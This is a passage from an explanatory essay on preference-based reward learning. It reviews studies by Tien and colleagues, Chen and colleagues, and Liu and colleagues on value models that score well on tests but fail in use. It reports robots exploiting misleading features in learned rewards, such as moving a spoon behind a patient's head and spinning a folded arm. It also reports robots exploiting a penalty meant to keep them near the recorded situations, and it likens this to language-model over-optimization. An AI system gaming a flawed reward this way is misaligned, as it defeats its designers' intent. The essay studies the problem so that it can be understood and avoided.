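Freedman and colleagues suggest that robots should err towards assuming too many options, since the worst class of error occurs only when the robot leaves out some real ones. This is reasonable advice for their grids, but it would not have helped with the peanuts. That robot left out no real options and assumed one too many. Because the shopper had noticed only one pack, her choice was still the worst on the robot's list.

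### Value models that pass the test and fail in use

A learner can also go wrong when its model of the person is exactly right. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) used a simulated teacher that made no mistakes when comparing recorded attempts at a task. They fitted a neural network to the teacher's answers and trained a robot on the resulting value model. The three tasks were touching a target with an arm (Reacher), feeding a patient with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a patient's arm.

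| Task | Comparisons | Accuracy on new pairs | Robot's success rate | Success rate with the true rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 780 | 93.9% | 4.0% | 82.7% |
| Reacher | 7,140 | 96.2% | 5.3% | 82.7% |
| Reacher | 52,326 | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 780 | 89.1% | 5.7% | 99.0% |
| Feeding | 7,140 | 96.0% | 43.7% | 99.0% |
| Feeding | 52,326 | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 780 | 86.9% | 0% | 97.0% |
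| Scratching | 7,140 | 91.8% | 0.3% | 97.0% |
| Scratching | 52,326 | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

More comparisons helped a lot with feeding but hardly at all with scratching. In Reacher, the success rate rose slightly, but the robot's average score on the true rewards fell from −13.3 with 780 comparisons to −42.7 with 52,326. A robot trained on the true rewards scored −5.6. In each task, the value model fitted to the largest dataset scored the failing robot's behaviour higher than that of the robot trained on the true rewards, so poor training of the robots doesn't explain the failures.

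For example, nearly all the feeding robot's recorded attempts brought the spoon towards the mouth from the front. Spoons closer to the mouth therefore tended to be further back, and the value model learned to reward being further back. It could rank the recorded attempts well and still give its highest scores to a spoon behind the patient's head. In the Reacher recordings, faster arm movement was correlated with slightly higher rewards, so the robot folded its arm and spun.

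Removing irrelevant measurements such as joint speeds greatly improved results on Reacher. It did not help with feeding, where the misleading measurement, the spoon's position relative to the mouth, was relevant to the task. Leaving out relevant information was worse. When Tien and colleagues hid what happened to the food, the success rate in a feeding test fell from 97% to 4%, in line with Park and Collins' finding that missing outcomes raise error sharply. The robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. A robot trained on the true rewards with the same restricted view succeeded 99% of the time, so the hidden information mattered for learning the values but not for doing the task.

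The robot scratched considerably better when Tien and colleagues gave the network one more measurement, which recorded whether the robot had just scratched the itch properly. The network already had the positions and forces needed to calculate this but had not learned to combine them, even from 52,326 error-free comparisons.

Those comparisons contain less variety than their number suggests. They cover every pair of 324 attempts, while the 780 comparisons cover every pair of 40, so there were 67 times as many comparisons but only about eight times as many attempts. New kinds of attempts might have helped more than new pairs of old ones. Tien and colleagues tried a version of this over 50 rounds. In each round, they had the teacher compare ten attempts by the latest robot with all the earlier ones, then updated the value model and the robot. The robots still performed poorly, which is surprising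 because the new attempts should have included the behaviour that the model overrated. Tien and colleagues describe the test as preliminary, and each round included only a little retraining.

When a noisy teacher mislabelled just under 3% of the pairs, accuracy stayed high but the robots did much worse, and more comparisons seemed to hurt. In the feeding task, the value model trained on noisy answers was closer to the true rewards on the recorded attempts than the model trained on perfect answers, with EPIC distances of 0.136 and 0.165. On the situations that the robots reached during training, the model trained on noisy answers was farther from the true rewards, with a distance of 0.164 compared with 0.130.

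This resembles the over-optimization of language models. Tien and colleagues also tried penalizing the robots for straying from the recorded situations, but the robots learned to exploit that too. More comparisons did mostly fix the value model for HalfCheetah, the running robot, whose true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed. The model scored a bad runner above a good one when trained on 780 comparisons, but scored the good one clearly higher when trained on 52,326.

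### Are sample efficiency and robustness the same ability?

A commenter on *the bitter lesson is wrong*, a LessWrong post about whether AI progress comes mainly from scale, argues that sample efficiency and robustness in new situations are the same thing. An efficient learner can correctly fill wide gaps between its observations, so it should also do better just outside their range, where the nearest observation is equally far away. On this view, staying aligned in completely unfamiliar situations would require unlimited sample efficiency. The commenter compares this with AlphaZero, a program that mastered Go without human games, but adds that AlphaZero did not have to stay aligned with anyone's values.

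The feeding robot makes the idea plausible. A learner that guessed from a few attempts that distance to the mouth is what matters would need fewer comparisons and would also avoid moving the spoon behind the patient's head. Wynn and colleagues' programs also tended to score higher, both during practice and on new actions, when their measure of similarity was more like that of humans.

*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) provides a more direct test, following up the work of Tien and colleagues with six small grid tasks that contain misleading clues. In three of them, the robot carries a glass of water that ripples when the robot moves and settles when it stops. The robot often stops at the goal in the recordings, so a value model may learn to reward still water instead of reaching the goal.

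IMPEC keeps a ranked list of recorded attempts. It picks the attempt whose place in the ranking should be most informative, and the teacher compares that attempt with a few others until its place is found. The remaining comparisons follow from the order, so ranking 30 attempts gives up to 435 comparisons from far fewer answers. In a task with lava, robots trained with IMPEC had an average return of 17.7, compared with 8.7 for robots trained with the same number of answers to random comparisons. Over 25 runs, IMPEC failed in two and random comparisons in six, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.08).

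More data eventually helped the ordinary method too. With 900 random comparisons, some runs still failed, and the results became as consistent as IMPEC's only with 1,500. That is five times the 300 answers IMPEC used, 150 for its starting comparisons and 150 to build its ranking. Chen and colleagues call it ten times the data because they count only the starting comparisons. By either count, IMPEC was more efficient, and it was also more robust, which supports the commenter's view.

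Methods designed for efficiency were not reliably more robust. Choosing pairs by information gain, the standard form of active querying, was not significantly better than choosing them at random on any of the six tasks. On the simplest task, its average return was 7.3, compared with 12.9 for random pairs. The robots failed when the value model relied on the misleading clue, and choosing pairs by information gain often didn't prevent that.

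Whether a method counts as efficient depends on how researchers measure efficiency. Tien and colleagues' Reacher model was very efficient by accuracy on familiar pairs, reaching 93.9% with only 780 comparisons, but the robot trained on it succeeded 4% of the time. If researchers instead count the observations needed for good behaviour in unfamiliar situations, an efficient method is robust by definition. The commenter's claim is therefore most useful as a reason to measure efficiency on unfamiliar cases.

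The claim also doesn't cover errors about how people choose. The canteen learner sees the same choice between cake and fruit every day, so its observations have no gaps, but it still becomes confident in a wrong conclusion after very few lunches.

It is also hard to decide which situations count as close to each other. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (October 2026), Liu, Bhatia and colleagues measured how training a language model on one value changes its behaviour on others. They took 66 values from the document in which Anthropic describes how its models should behave, and trained separate copies of four language models on each of 49 of them. One version of the training used 4,000 comparisons per value. They then tested each copy on thousands of invented dilemmas in which two values conflict, with another language model as the judge. A model that acted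 on a value in 60% of the relevant dilemmas before training on a different value, and in 80% afterwards, scored 0.5 because it had closed half of the gap to 100%.

Liu and colleagues tried to predict these scores before training. The similarity between written descriptions of two values was almost useless, with a rank correlation of 0.05. Comparing the model's internal activity worked better. For each value, they averaged the difference in activity between responses that support the value and responses that oppose it, then compared these averages across values. The best methods of this kind reached a correlation of 0.45, out of a possible 0.89 for any measure that treats the influence between two values as equal in both directions. Two values that look alike to a person may therefore differ greatly in the model, and a developer can't judge from the wording alone how much a set of comparisons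 about one value will affect others.

The researchers also trained one model on each of 64 sets of six values, then inserted a reply that went against those values into the conversation and checked whether the model still kept to them. Models kept to their values better when the values in the set were similar in internal activity (a correlation of 0.43), while similarity between the values' descriptions made no significant difference. A developer could compare internal activity to look for badly matched values before collecting any preferences, although this correlation leaves most of the variation in robustness unexplained.
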